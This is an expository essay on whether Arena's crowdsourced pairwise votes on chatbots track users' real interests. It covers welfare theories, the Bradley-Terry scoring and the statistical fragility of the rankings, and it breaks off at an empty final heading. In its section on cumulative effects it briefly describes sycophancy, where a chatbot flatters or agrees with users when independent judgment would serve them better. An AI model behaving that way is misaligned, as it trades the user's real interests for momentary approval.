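# Can crowdsourced pairwise voting measure whether chatbots serve human interests?

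## What does a crowd vote record, and what would it mean to serve someone's interests?

Arena is a public website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. Anyone can type in a question, get answers from two unnamed chatbots, and say which answer is better. Arena turns millions of these votes into a ranking that AI companies, their customers and their investors all watch. A high rank shows that people liked a chatbot's answers. It is much less clear whether it also shows that the chatbot is good for people, since people often like things that do them no good.

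A single comparison is called a battle. In one battle, a woman with some savings might ask whether to pay off her student loan early or put the money into her pension. Answer A is a short reply that the choice depends on the loan's interest rate, followed by a question about what her rate is. Answer B is longer, with headings, a table, opening praise for her planning and a recommendation to pay off the loan. She can put follow-up questions to both chatbots before she decides. She then picks A, B, a tie or both bad, and the chatbots' names appear only after she votes, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site draws a new pair of chatbots after every vote, even within the same chat, and counts only votes cast while the names are hidden.

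Her vote records approval, meaning that she preferred one answer to the other at that moment. It doesn't record her reasons. Nor does it record the rate on her loan, whether she paid it off, or how she saw it two years later, all of which bear on her interests, meaning what makes her life go better. People's interests include an answer's later effects as well as its immediate ones, and its effects on people who never saw it.

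### From student project to industry yardstick

Arena began in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. A handful of doctoral students and undergraduates ran it within LMSYS, a research collective that also built the chatbot Vicuna. In September 2024 the project moved to its own website and took the name LMArena. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a way to give the project more independence. The founders turned it into a company in April 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses that September. In January 2026 Arena dropped the "LM", which stood for language models, saying the site had outgrown it.

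In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported totals in June 2026 of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though some parts of the site don't offer a vote. The main text leaderboard had far fewer votes. Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 on 427 models as of 22 November, a third of them in a category for software and IT services. Arena runs more than a dozen leaderboards, including ones for images, video and web design. It also collects votes from people who know which chatbots they are comparing, but excludes them from the rankings. Those two facts may explain much of the difference between 9 million and 82 million.

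Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's annualized revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, reached $100 million in June 2026, more than three times the December figure. Constantin added that customers pay by use, so the income may not recur. In October, the news site HedgeCo.Net reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) that the new funding valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

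Votes on Arena help shape future chatbots as well as grade current ones. Developers test unreleased models there under code names, and The Next Web (2026) reported that labs consult the rankings before releases and product decisions. Arena also shares some visitor feedback with developers to help them build better models "for people like you", according to its *How It Works*. If people approve of things that do not serve them, developers will learn to supply those things. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invested in Arena, would like the public to rely on the rankings even more. Its *Investing in LMArena* looks forward to "Arena-tested" becoming a seal of approval for AI. The firm has a stake in that outcome, but buyers might come to read the score that way.

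The people who run Arena have described what it measures in broader terms as the site has grown. In *Chatbot Arena*, their slides for a 2024 conference, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". In their sample battle, the voter chose a correct, well-organized answer over one based on a misreading of the question. This is the easy case, in which a careful reader can see which answer is better. By June 2025 LMArena was describing a leaderboard of the models that "people genuinely prefer". A year later Angelopoulos told voters that they were "guiding AI towards your values" and likened their votes to votes in a democracy. Arena's *Careers* page now says that AI must benefit people, and that aligning it with human value means measuring its real-world impact on them.

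Satisfaction, preference, values and impact are different things, and a battle still records only a preference. Arena's recent products suggest that the company recognizes some of these differences. It has added measurements of factual accuracy and of how well AI agents carry out tasks. When it announced the October funding, it also launched an Alignment Index, which is meant to show how far AI systems depart from people's values when people actually use them.

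### What are a person's interests?

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it means to serve someone's interests. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted their answers into three groups, based on pleasant experience, satisfied desires, and goods that count whether or not anyone wants them.

Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) is the classic statement of the view that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Bentham valued a pleasure by how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is, how soon it comes, whether more pleasure or pain will follow from it, and how many people it reaches. A vote could record a little of this, since the woman with the loan may have enjoyed answer B more or come away from it less worried. Even then the vote is a rough measure, because it ranks the answers without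 showing how much better one felt than the other, and because she may well vote for the less pleasant answer if she thinks it is right. The vote does not record the rest of Bentham's list. For example, it won't change if she follows B's advice and runs short of cash in the spring, although Bentham would count the pain that followed.

Even on the view that a life goes well when people get what they want, a vote may not show whether an answer served the voter's interests. Much of economics relies on this view when it infers people's welfare from their choices. But she presumably wants to be secure when she is old and free of debt before then, and wants an answer only as a means to that. Her vote shows that B satisfied her wish for an answer she liked, but it shows that B advanced the larger wish only if she judged the advice correctly. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), formulated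 a version of the theory that deals with such mistakes, in which a person's good on the whole is what they would want now if they could accurately foresee, and fully imagine, the consequences of every course open to them. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour and which may rest on false beliefs, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully.

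A vote is a manifest preference. How well it stands in for a true preference depends on how much the voter knows, which varies greatly between prompts. Someone who asks for a joke knows almost everything that matters once they have read it, and someone who asks for a short program can run it. But someone who asks about tax usually asks because they do not know the answer, so they are badly placed to judge which of two confident replies is correct.

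Parfit raised a further difficulty for desire theories that applies to anything people use daily. In his example, someone gives you an addictive drug and a free supply for life. The drug brings no pleasure, but you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. If we add up each satisfied desire, the drug has made your life much better, yet hardly anyone would choose that life. Parfit thought it more plausible to ask what people want for their lives as a whole, or for large parts of them. Arena's ranking pools small, daily preferences, and nobody there votes on whether they want to be a person who takes every decision to a chatbot.

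Other theories, which go back to Aristotle, hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A well-known modern list, in John Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), consists of life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Suppose that answer A, by asking for the interest rate, would have led the woman to understand how the two options compare and work out the choice herself. By Finnis's list she would have gained something, even if she found the question tiresome and voted for B. Her vote doesn't settle which answer was better for her, but it can still be evidence, just as a pupil's report that a lesson was clear is some evidence that the pupil learned. Someone would have to check it against what she now understands. The standing objection to such theories is that somebody has to write the list,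 and the objection is stronger when that might be a company that grades chatbots for millions of strangers.

These theories agree more in ordinary cases than their defenders' disputes suggest. Sound advice about a loan will tend to spare her distress, get her what she wants and leave her better informed. So we can test Arena before philosophers settle which theory is right. Under any of them, voting for a response is different from benefiting from it, and measuring how closely the two are related requires facts from outside the battle.

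### When does a score measure what people take it for?

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, because nobody can observe these qualities directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, gave the standard answer. A measure has construct validity if it captures what people use it to stand for. Since no one can compare the score with the quality itself, the support has to come from a network of predictions. The score should change with whatever the theory links to the quality, and it should stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Samuel Messick later distinguished two ways in which a test can fail. It may leave out part of the quality, as would happen if voters ignored next year's consequences. It may also pick up something else, as would happen if a neat table could win votes for a wrong answer.

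A score's validity depends on how it is used, so Arena's ranking can be sound for one purpose and unsound for another. Reading it as a record of which answers Arena's visitors prefer requires little inference beyond the votes, and the remaining worries are about statistics and cheating. Reading it as a measure of human interests requires testable predictions. People who use higher-ranked chatbots should end up better off, by some measure other than votes, than people who use lower-ranked ones.

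On the current leaderboard, such a prediction would rest on small differences in votes. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with a score of 1,527, and a version of Meta's Muse Spark was fifteenth with 1,493. Arena calculates these scores from the votes using the Bradley–Terry model, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of decided battles. A 34-point lead means winning about 55%, so voters evidently prefer Gemini 4 Carbon on average, but only slightly. A separate study would be needed to find out whether the people who use the two models fare any differently.

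Evidence that links votes to interests has to close three gaps. The most obvious is between how a voter judges an answer now and how the same voter would judge it later. The woman votes before she has done anything with her money. A program that looks clean today can fail next month, and someone who dislikes blunt criticism of their business plan may be grateful for it months later. Researchers can follow up with voters to see what happened. Where a question has a known answer, they can also check the chatbot's response immediately, without waiting for the voter to find out whether it was right.

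A separate problem is that a vote leaves out the views of other people the response affects. A landlord who asks for a stern letter to a tenant can vote on the result, but the tenant cannot. A student may be delighted with an essay that misleads a teacher. Arena's voters also have to stand in for the much larger group of people who use chatbots but never visit the site. Asking voters to think harder does not help much with either problem, because other people have the missing information.

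When voters compare two replies, the hardest thing for them to see is how the effect of one answer differs from the effect of habitual use. Suppose a lonely man writes to a chatbot at midnight and gets two replies, and the warmer one really is the better reply to that message. Two hundred such nights may still leave him with fewer friends, so the combined votes could mislead even if each one was right. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users when independent judgment would serve them better, probably does its damage through repetition, since a little flattery does most people no harm. Because Arena draws new chatbots after each vote, its voters do not use one chatbot for weeks as customers do, and only studies of prolonged use can measure these cumulative effects.

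### The case for votes

Crowd votes have several advantages over the alternatives. Voters don't know which chatbot wrote which answer, so a famous name doesn't help. They also bring their own questions, and LMArena reported in 2025 that around 70% of each month's prompts were new. Developers can raise a model's score on a fixed test just by training it on the test questions. They can't train it on questions that visitors haven't asked yet, although they can still learn the style of answer that visitors tend to like. Voters are unpaid and can leave without voting when they are unsure, which removes one reason for clicking at random.

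A deeper argument for voting draws on *On Liberty* (1859), in which John Stuart Mill argued that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. The woman with the loan knows whether debt keeps her awake, whether she trusts her pension fund and whether she may need the money for a sick parent. An expert who grades the two answers knows none of this. Every substitute for voting also lets someone else decide what counts as good. Whoever writes a benchmark chooses the questions, and a panel of experts chooses the criteria. On Arena no official decides what is good for the voter, and people with reason to distrust officials may value that more than any gain in accuracy.

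This argument is strong about people's goals but much weaker about how to reach them. The woman is the authority on whether she cares more about being free of debt or about her old age, but she has no special insight into whether B's arithmetic is right. Mill trusted human judgment because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, and a battle ends before she has had either. His principle also protects her freedom to use whichever chatbot she likes, but it does not establish that the pooled choices of strangers show what is good for her. Replacing the voters with experts creates the opposite problem, because an expert can check the arithmetic but does not know what she wants the money for.

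## How do votes become a ranking, and what can the score not say?

When the woman with the loan votes for answer B, she adds one result between two of the 427 chatbots on Arena's text leaderboard. Those chatbots could form about 91,000 pairs, many of which have never been matched because Arena retired the older chatbot before the newer one arrived. Counting wins would favor chatbots that mostly faced weak opponents, so Arena compares chatbots through the opponents they share, using a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

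### The formula

The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot *i* a single number, its strength sᵢ. The chance that *i* beats *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Equal strengths give a 50% chance of winning, and the chance rises towards 100% as the lead grows. The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the natural logarithm of the odds that *i* beats *j* is sᵢ − sⱼ. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If *i* beats *j* at odds of 3 to 2, and *j* beats *k* at 3 to 2, then *i* should beat *k* at 9 to 4, even if no voter has compared *i* with *k*.

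Nobody can observe the strengths, so Arena works backwards from the votes. For any proposed set of strengths, the formula gives a probability for every vote that people actually cast. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood of the whole record, and Arena chooses the strengths that make it as large as possible. In practice it maximizes the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum over all battles *n*:

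ℓ(s) = Σ wₙ [ yₙ log pₙ + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − pₙ) ]

Here pₙ is the predicted chance that the first chatbot wins, and wₙ is a weight. The result yₙ is 1 if the first chatbot won and 0 if it lost. The original model doesn't allow for ties, but Arena counts each one as half a win for each chatbot, so yₙ is ½ (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*). The code that LMSYS published for the leaderboard counted "both bad" votes as ties, so a voter who found both answers useless had the same effect on the ranking as one who found both excellent.

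Until December 2023, Arena used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so recent games count for more. That makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a fixed version of a chatbot stays the same, so nothing is lost by fitting all its votes at once. Chiang and colleagues reported that switching to this method made the ratings much more stable.

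The new scores still look like chess ratings. Arena stretches the strengths so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, then adds a constant:

Arena score = (400 / ln 10) × s + constant ≈ 173.7 × s + constant

The constant is arbitrary because the formula uses only differences between scores. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena set it by giving an older chatbot, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a score of 1,114.

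### An example with three chatbots

Suppose three chatbots, Ash, Birch and Cedar, join a leaderboard. In 100 battles Ash beats Birch 60 to 40, and in another 100 Birch beats Cedar 60 to 40. Each result gives the winner odds of 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of about 70 points in score. If we set Birch at 1,000, Ash scores 1,070 and Cedar 930. Ash and Cedar haven't battled each other, but their scores imply that Ash would win 69% of the time.

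Now 100 voters compare Ash with Cedar, and Ash wins only 60 to 40. No set of scores can fit all three results, since two gaps of 70 points cannot add up to a third gap of 70. The likelihood settles on a compromise:

| Battle | Actual result | Predicted win rate at first | Predicted win rate after the new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash against Birch | 60–40 | 60% | 57% |
| Birch against Cedar | 60–40 | 60% | 57% |
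| Ash against Cedar | 60–40 | 69% | 63% |

Ash now scores 1,047 and Cedar 953, with Birch still at 1,000. The 300 votes are about three and a half times as probable under these scores as under the first set. None of the three predictions is exactly right, but the predicted total of wins for each chatbot is. Ash won 120 battles, and the new scores predict 120. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood always makes each chatbot's predicted wins equal its actual wins, with each battle counted at its weight.

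The example also shows why Arena needs the weights. Suppose the site had shown Ash and Cedar together ten times as often, with voters' tastes unchanged, so that Ash won 600 to 400. An unweighted fit would give that result more influence than the others, and Ash's lead over Birch would shrink from 47 points to 37.

To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues divided each battle's weight by the probability that the site would draw that pair, so that every pair counts equally in the target. This matters because Arena has deliberately shown some pairs more often than others, especially pairs of similar strength, because extra votes on them are most informative. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records an improved version from July 2025, which gives battles less weight the more often they appear. This version helps new chatbots with few votes and retired ones that can't collect any more.

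Arena also removes some votes before fitting its model. In July 2025 it was discarding around 10% because they repeated very common prompts, and under 4% because someone had tried to make a chatbot reveal its name. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from ordinary one-to-one chats that it occasionally turns into battles. In these, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a chatbot did better if its maker had also made the one used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to the model for each influence to separate it from the chatbots' own scores. Style control, its adjustment for length and formatting, works similarly. The converted chats never produce a tie or a "both bad" vote. A visitor who dislikes both answers can skip the vote, and Arena then leaves the battle out.

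### How large are the gaps at the top?

A score estimated from votes has a margin of error. Arena used to estimate it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing thousands of battles at random from the record, refitting the scores, and measuring how much they change. It now uses a formula that gives almost the same answer with much less computing. Chiang and colleagues chose a version of the formula that remains valid for large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In that case, the margin of error applies to the best compromise scores, like Ash's 1,047, and not to the true win rate of any particular pair.

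*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the leaderboards from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported the scores for 16–22 November. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 ± 10 points from 4,262 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520 ± 5 from 27,193 votes. The intervals overlap, so we can't tell from these votes which model is stronger.

Arena handles this by publishing a range of possible ranks next to each chatbot's position. A chatbot's best possible rank is one more than the number of chatbots whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one more than the number of other chatbots whose upper limit is above this chatbot's lower limit. On the rounded figures, Carbon could be anywhere from first to third, and Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points, could be as high as third.

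We can put the gaps on Arena's own board of 22 November into the formula to see what they mean for voters:

| Higher-scoring chatbot | Lower-scoring chatbot | Gap in points | Win rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High), 7th | Claude Opus 4.7 (High), 10th | 2 | 50.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 1st | Gemini 4 Argon, 2nd | 7 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 1st | Claude Opus 4.7 (High), 10th | 26 | 53.7% |
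| Gemini 4 Carbon, 1st | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91 | 62.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 1st | Granite 4.1 8B | 222 | 78.2% |

A 100-point gap corresponds to a 64% win rate. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each chatbot, so such rates somewhat understate how often the stronger chatbot wins when there is a winner. If a third of battles were ties, a 64% rate would mean that the stronger chatbot won about 71% of the rest. For a 2-point gap, the difference is negligible.

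Even first place can depend on a gap that small. In the first week of September, IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 1,507 to 1,505. The formula implies that about 503 of every 1,000 people comparing the two would prefer the leader. Shrinking the margin of error to the size of that advantage would take roughly 116,000 decided battles between them.

The larger gaps are real differences in what voters prefer, but they are still modest. Arena lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash as offering solid performance at a hundredth of the price, and the formula predicts that it would win 37% of its battles against the leader. Someone choosing a chatbot for routine questions might reasonably pick it. The gap doesn't show how much the losing answers mattered, because the statistical model has no term for what was at stake. A voter who slightly preferred one joke to another and a voter who spotted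 a dangerous error in a medical answer each add one vote.

### A ranking without a zero

Predicted votes depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every score would not change them. A score of 1,527 therefore has no meaning by itself, and no score marks the point where a chatbot starts to do people more good than harm.

Suppose every chatbot on the list gave the woman the same bad advice about her loan, and only the clarity of their explanations differed. Voters would prefer the clearer explanations, and the leaderboard would rank the chatbots by clarity with narrow margins of error. If all of them then switched to good advice, without changing how clearly each explained it, the ranking could stay the same. More votes wouldn't reveal the change, because both situations would produce the same pattern of wins and losses.

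Like all relative measures, a ranking based on pairwise votes can show which chatbot does best without showing whether any of them is good. That may be enough for people who only want to choose between the available chatbots, provided that the votes track what is good for them. A regulator who wants to know whether chatbots are good for the public, or a school deciding whether to use one at all, needs a comparison with something that isn't on the leaderboard, such as a human adviser's answer or no answer at all.

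A vote of "both bad" is the one absolute judgment in a battle, because people are comparing the answers with some standard of their own and not only with each other. That standard has changed over time, which complicates the obvious remedy of publishing how often each chatbot's answers fall below it.

### Voters became harder to please

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only battles in which both chatbots were fixed versions, such as dated releases that the maker promises not to alter. So if people judged the same two chatbots differently a year later, the change had to come from the voters, their questions or the website.

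For the same pair, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. Most pairs were on the site for only part of the period, so this figure combines many shorter trends. In a simpler check of the fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose in every pair, and overall from 15.5% to 23.3%.

When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger chatbot about two-thirds of the time. In 2024 that share showed no trend, while "both bad" votes rose by about 14 points over seven and a half months. A change in the share of up to 1.9 points in either direction over that period would be within the margin of error. During 2023 the share fell by as much as 9 points, but there were few votes then, and they covered a small set of early chatbots.

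Chen and colleagues tested other explanations for the rise. It remained after they adjusted for language, subject and difficulty, and was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, which suggests that harder questions did not cause it. The rise also appeared among chatbots whose answers kept the same length. New instructions would often change answer length, so this is some evidence against companies having quietly changed how they ran supposedly fixed chatbots. Changes to the website did not account for the rise either.

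The best evidence that the voters changed comes from following individuals. Among voters whom the researchers could track for at least a month, "both bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. Experience on Arena can't fully explain the change, because people who arrived in 2024 were also harsher in their first recorded vote than people who arrived in 2023. The 2024 arrivals had presumably used better chatbots elsewhere.

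The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share, and they had no access to the text of the prompts. Their estimates ranged from about 1 to 2.6 points a month, depending on the method. But all of them were positive, and it is hard to think of a flaw that would produce a rise in so many different subsets.

The chatbots on the site improved a great deal over the same period. A typical one from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. But the share of "both bad" votes across all battles was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. Judging by that share, there had been no progress, and anyone who followed a single unchanged chatbot would have thought it was getting worse.

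Chiang and colleagues chose to have Arena's voters compare answers because it is difficult to make thousands of strangers apply the same marking scheme. A strict voter and a lenient voter can still agree on which of two answers is better. However, a comparison doesn't record how good either answer is, as a mark would.

The study implies that an absolute rating needs a date, because a satisfaction score of 80% in 2023 and one of 80% in 2026 may describe very different chatbots. Chen and colleagues suggest correcting for this drift by keeping some old chatbots in the battles and measuring how voters' treatment of them changes. When they used other chatbots to estimate the drift and subtracted it, the average monthly rise for a given chatbot fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

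That correction would make ratings from different years comparable, but it would not show which year's standard was better. Voters may have learned to notice errors that they used to miss, in which case the later verdicts are probably closer to their interests. Or they may have got used to good answers and become harder to impress. The study counts both changes as voters becoming pickier, and the votes alone can't show which one happened.

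### Does one number per chatbot fit the votes?

The Bradley–Terry model also includes a testable assumption about how people choose. The model follows from an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959: the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available.

In the standard counterexample to Luce's axiom, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even, so each of the three options would get a third of the commuters. In reality, near-copies take customers mainly from each other, so the drivers would keep driving and the two buses would split the other half.

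Arena never shows three answers together, so its votes cannot test the axiom directly, but they can test the rule it implies for pairs, that odds multiply along a chain. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They expected it to fail for closely related chatbots. When two chatbots are unrelated, voters will disagree about which of their many differences matter. Two versions of the same chatbot differ in only a few details, so the vote depends on those, and the better version should win more consistently than its score suggests.

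The votes fit this prediction. The larger version of Llama 3 won 64.7% of its 7,797 decided battles against the smaller one, but their results against other chatbots implied that it would win only 60.3%. These win rates correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 Arena points, and a single pair of scores can't match both.

Across the whole record, Bakshi and colleagues estimated that the gap in log-odds between two versions of one chatbot was 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. The estimated multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other chatbots from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed weaker effects in the same direction.

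They also tested the axiom by having four AI systems choose between two or three answers. Adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from that answer, as with the buses. But the effect was small, and most of it disappeared when they compared choices on the same prompt. AI judges are a doubtful substitute for people here. In ratings by human participants, they found a clear effect for only one pair of chatbots.

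The failure barely changes the leaderboard. Correcting the 2024 scores for family relationships moved chatbots by 2.2 points on average and none by more than 8, and no two closely related chatbots swapped places. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated chatbots, and the ordinary model describes those votes well. A different correction, based on how similar the answers were, moved some chatbots in the 2025 data by up to 21 points. That is about the gap between first and fifth place on the current leaderboard, so it could affect rankings where scores are close.

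The people most affected are developers who want to know whether a new version is better than the last one, and they would do better to look at direct battles between the two. Bakshi and colleagues calculated that about 260 direct votes would usually bring the estimated win rate to within 3 points of the truth, while battles against other opponents would leave an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many votes came in. This matters little when the two versions are nearly level. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's predicted win rate of 51.0% against Gemini 4 Argon would rise only to 51.4% with the largest multiplier.

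The votes fit at least two explanations of the pattern. It could come from how a person compares two similar answers, or from lasting differences in what voters want, which a single score averages away.

### When two votes decide first place

More alarmingly, removing just a few votes can change which chatbot ranks first. Huang and colleagues searched a public set of 57,477 Arena votes for the smallest number that would do this and found it was two, or about 0.003%. Without those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview overtook GPT-4-0125-preview, a later version of the same chatbot. Removing three votes changed which chatbots were in the top five.

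Both deleted votes were surprising losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, one to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and the other to a chatbot that ranked 45th. Upsets like these have an unusually strong effect because, under the likelihood, a vote pulls on a chatbot's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. If a chatbot has a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pulls it up.

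The researchers chose these two votes because removing them would affect the ranking most. Removing two at random would almost never have changed the leader. The percentage also makes the result seem more dramatic than it is, because the denominator includes every battle on the site, and many of those involved neither of the top two models.

The result was possible because the race was so close. If 1,000 people compared two chatbots and split 501 to 499, removing three of the winner's votes would reverse the order. If they split 640 to 360, roughly what a 100-point lead would produce, reversing the order would require removing 281. Huang and colleagues also found that chatbots with similar scores were the easiest to reorder in the real data.

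Their other tests make Arena look less unusual. In a record of 109,892 professional basketball games, removing 17 was enough to change the top team, yet people still consider basketball results meaningful. Among the rankings based on human votes, the hardest to change was MT-bench, which used 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. Changing its top chatbot required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The researchers suggest that the experts and the better questions explain this. They may be right, but MT-bench compared only six chatbots, and a short list is less likely to have two nearly equal leaders.

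Today's leaderboard has far more votes, but the top scores are also close, and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, is new and has only 4,262 votes. By a rough calculation that ignores Arena's weighting, removing fewer than a hundred well-chosen wins from Carbon's record would put Gemini 4 Argon first. Those wins are about 0.001% of all the votes on the leaderboard. No similarly small deletion would bring Granite 4.1 8B, which is 222 points behind, near the top.

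## Whose interests does an average vote represent?

The woman with the loan might want a short answer that helps her work out the choice, while her neighbour with a similar loan might want a table and a firm recommendation. If both vote on Arena, the Bradley–Terry model treats them as if they wanted the same things and their votes differed only by chance. Researchers call lasting differences between voters "rater heterogeneity".

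*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. A voter's income, profession or age is hidden context if the record shows only which answer won. The paper is about training chatbots. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a program fits the Bradley–Terry formula to their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Arena uses the same formula to score whole chatbots, so the paper's main result also applies to leaderboards.

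### How the formula settles disagreements

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people disagree for hidden reasons, the fitted scores put the options in order of their Borda count. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician, proposed this voting rule in the eighteenth century. An option's Borda count is the share of voters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. With m options,

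BC(a) = [1 / (m − 1)] × Σ P(a random voter prefers a to b)

where the sum runs over every rival b.

The proof assumes unlimited votes, an equal chance for every pair to appear, and a separate score for each option, with no limits on its value. Arena meets the condition on scores, has enough votes on most chatbots to come close to the condition on votes, and uses weights to approximate equal chances for every pair. The result follows because fitting the scores makes each chatbot's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If all the chatbots face each other equally often, a higher score means more predicted wins, so the chatbot with more actual wins must have the higher score.

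The Borda count can disagree with a direct vote. Suppose a leaderboard has three chatbots, Elm, Fir and Hazel, and two groups of voters:

| Share of voters | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Elm | Fir | Hazel |
| 40% | Fir | Hazel | Elm |

Elm wins 60% of its battles against each rival, so its Borda count (average win rate) is 60%. Fir wins only 40% against Elm but 100% against Hazel, so its Borda count is 70%. The fitted scores therefore put Fir first, about 53 points ahead of Elm, and predict that Fir would win 58% of their battles, although it actually wins 40%. If the site then retires Hazel, Elm takes a 70-point lead over Fir, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

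Putting Fir first is defensible, because everyone likes it best or second best, whereas 40% of voters like Elm least. The Borda count favors widely acceptable chatbots, and some people would choose it for that reason. But a reader would be wrong to assume here that most people prefer the first chatbot on the list to the second. Arena's real votes are much less lopsided than these, so such reversals are probably rarer and smaller there.

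### Two populations with identical votes

A single score can also hide whether voters have split into camps. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues describe two imaginary populations choosing between six chatbots, A to F. In the first, 60% of people rank the chatbots in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking that puts F fourth. In both populations, each chatbot wins 60% of its battles against any chatbot later in the alphabet. The model therefore gives the chatbots the same scores in both, with A first and F last, about 118 points behind A.

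Now suppose that everyone tries the top three chatbots and keeps the one they like best:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite chatbots | A (60%), F (40%) | A (50%), B (30%), C (20%) |
| Top three on the leaderboard | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| People who find their favourite there | 60% | 100% |
| People who find only their three least favourite | 40% | none |

These populations produce identical pairwise results, so no statistical method can tell them apart from those results alone. A method would also need a record of which votes came from the same person, because everyone who prefers F to A also prefers E to B in the first population, while no one who prefers F to A does in the second.

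Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for rankings called local stability, taken from research on electing committees. A shortlist of k chatbots is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside chatbot to every chatbot on the list. The idea is that a shortlist of three should include a choice for any third of users who agree on what they want. A ranking passes if its top one, top two, top three and so on are all stable. The ranking for the first population fails at the top three because 40% of people prefer F to A, B and C, which is above the 33% limit.

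Moving F up to second place would fix this, but most people in that population consider F the worst of the six. The new list would work well as a shortlist on which nearly everyone can find something they like. It would be less useful to a school that has to choose one chatbot for all its pupils, because a high rank would no longer mean that a chatbot does well on average.

To produce stable rankings, Haghtalab and colleagues build the list in rounds. They ask each user for several comparisons, add chatbots that suit many of the users the list doesn't yet serve, set aside the users who now have a chatbot they like, and repeat the process with the rest. They prove that for a list of k chatbots, the share of users who would prefer some excluded chatbot to everything on the list is at most about 16/k. For a top ten that limit is 160%, so the theorem guarantees nothing for lists of the length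 most readers care about.

Their simulations were more encouraging. They took the 20 highest-scoring chatbots from a public set of Arena votes and fitted a ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They generated artificial users whose tastes varied around one of these rankings. The Bradley–Terry ranking broke the stability rule at the top four and top five when users stayed close to their category's ranking, and at the top five when they varied more. It met the rule when users varied widely, because no large group wanted the same thing. Both versions of the new method met the rule every time.

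This is evidence that the best chatbots differ by topic. It is weaker evidence that Arena's visitors fall into groups with different tastes, because the simulation assumed that each user had the tastes of one category, while a real visitor may ask about both code and recipes. The method also needs more comparisons from each voter than many will make. In sample runs, one version asked the typical user for 24 comparisons and the other for 5. On SEAL Showdown, a rival leaderboard, about 60% of participants took part in three battles or fewer, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

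### Small gains and large losses

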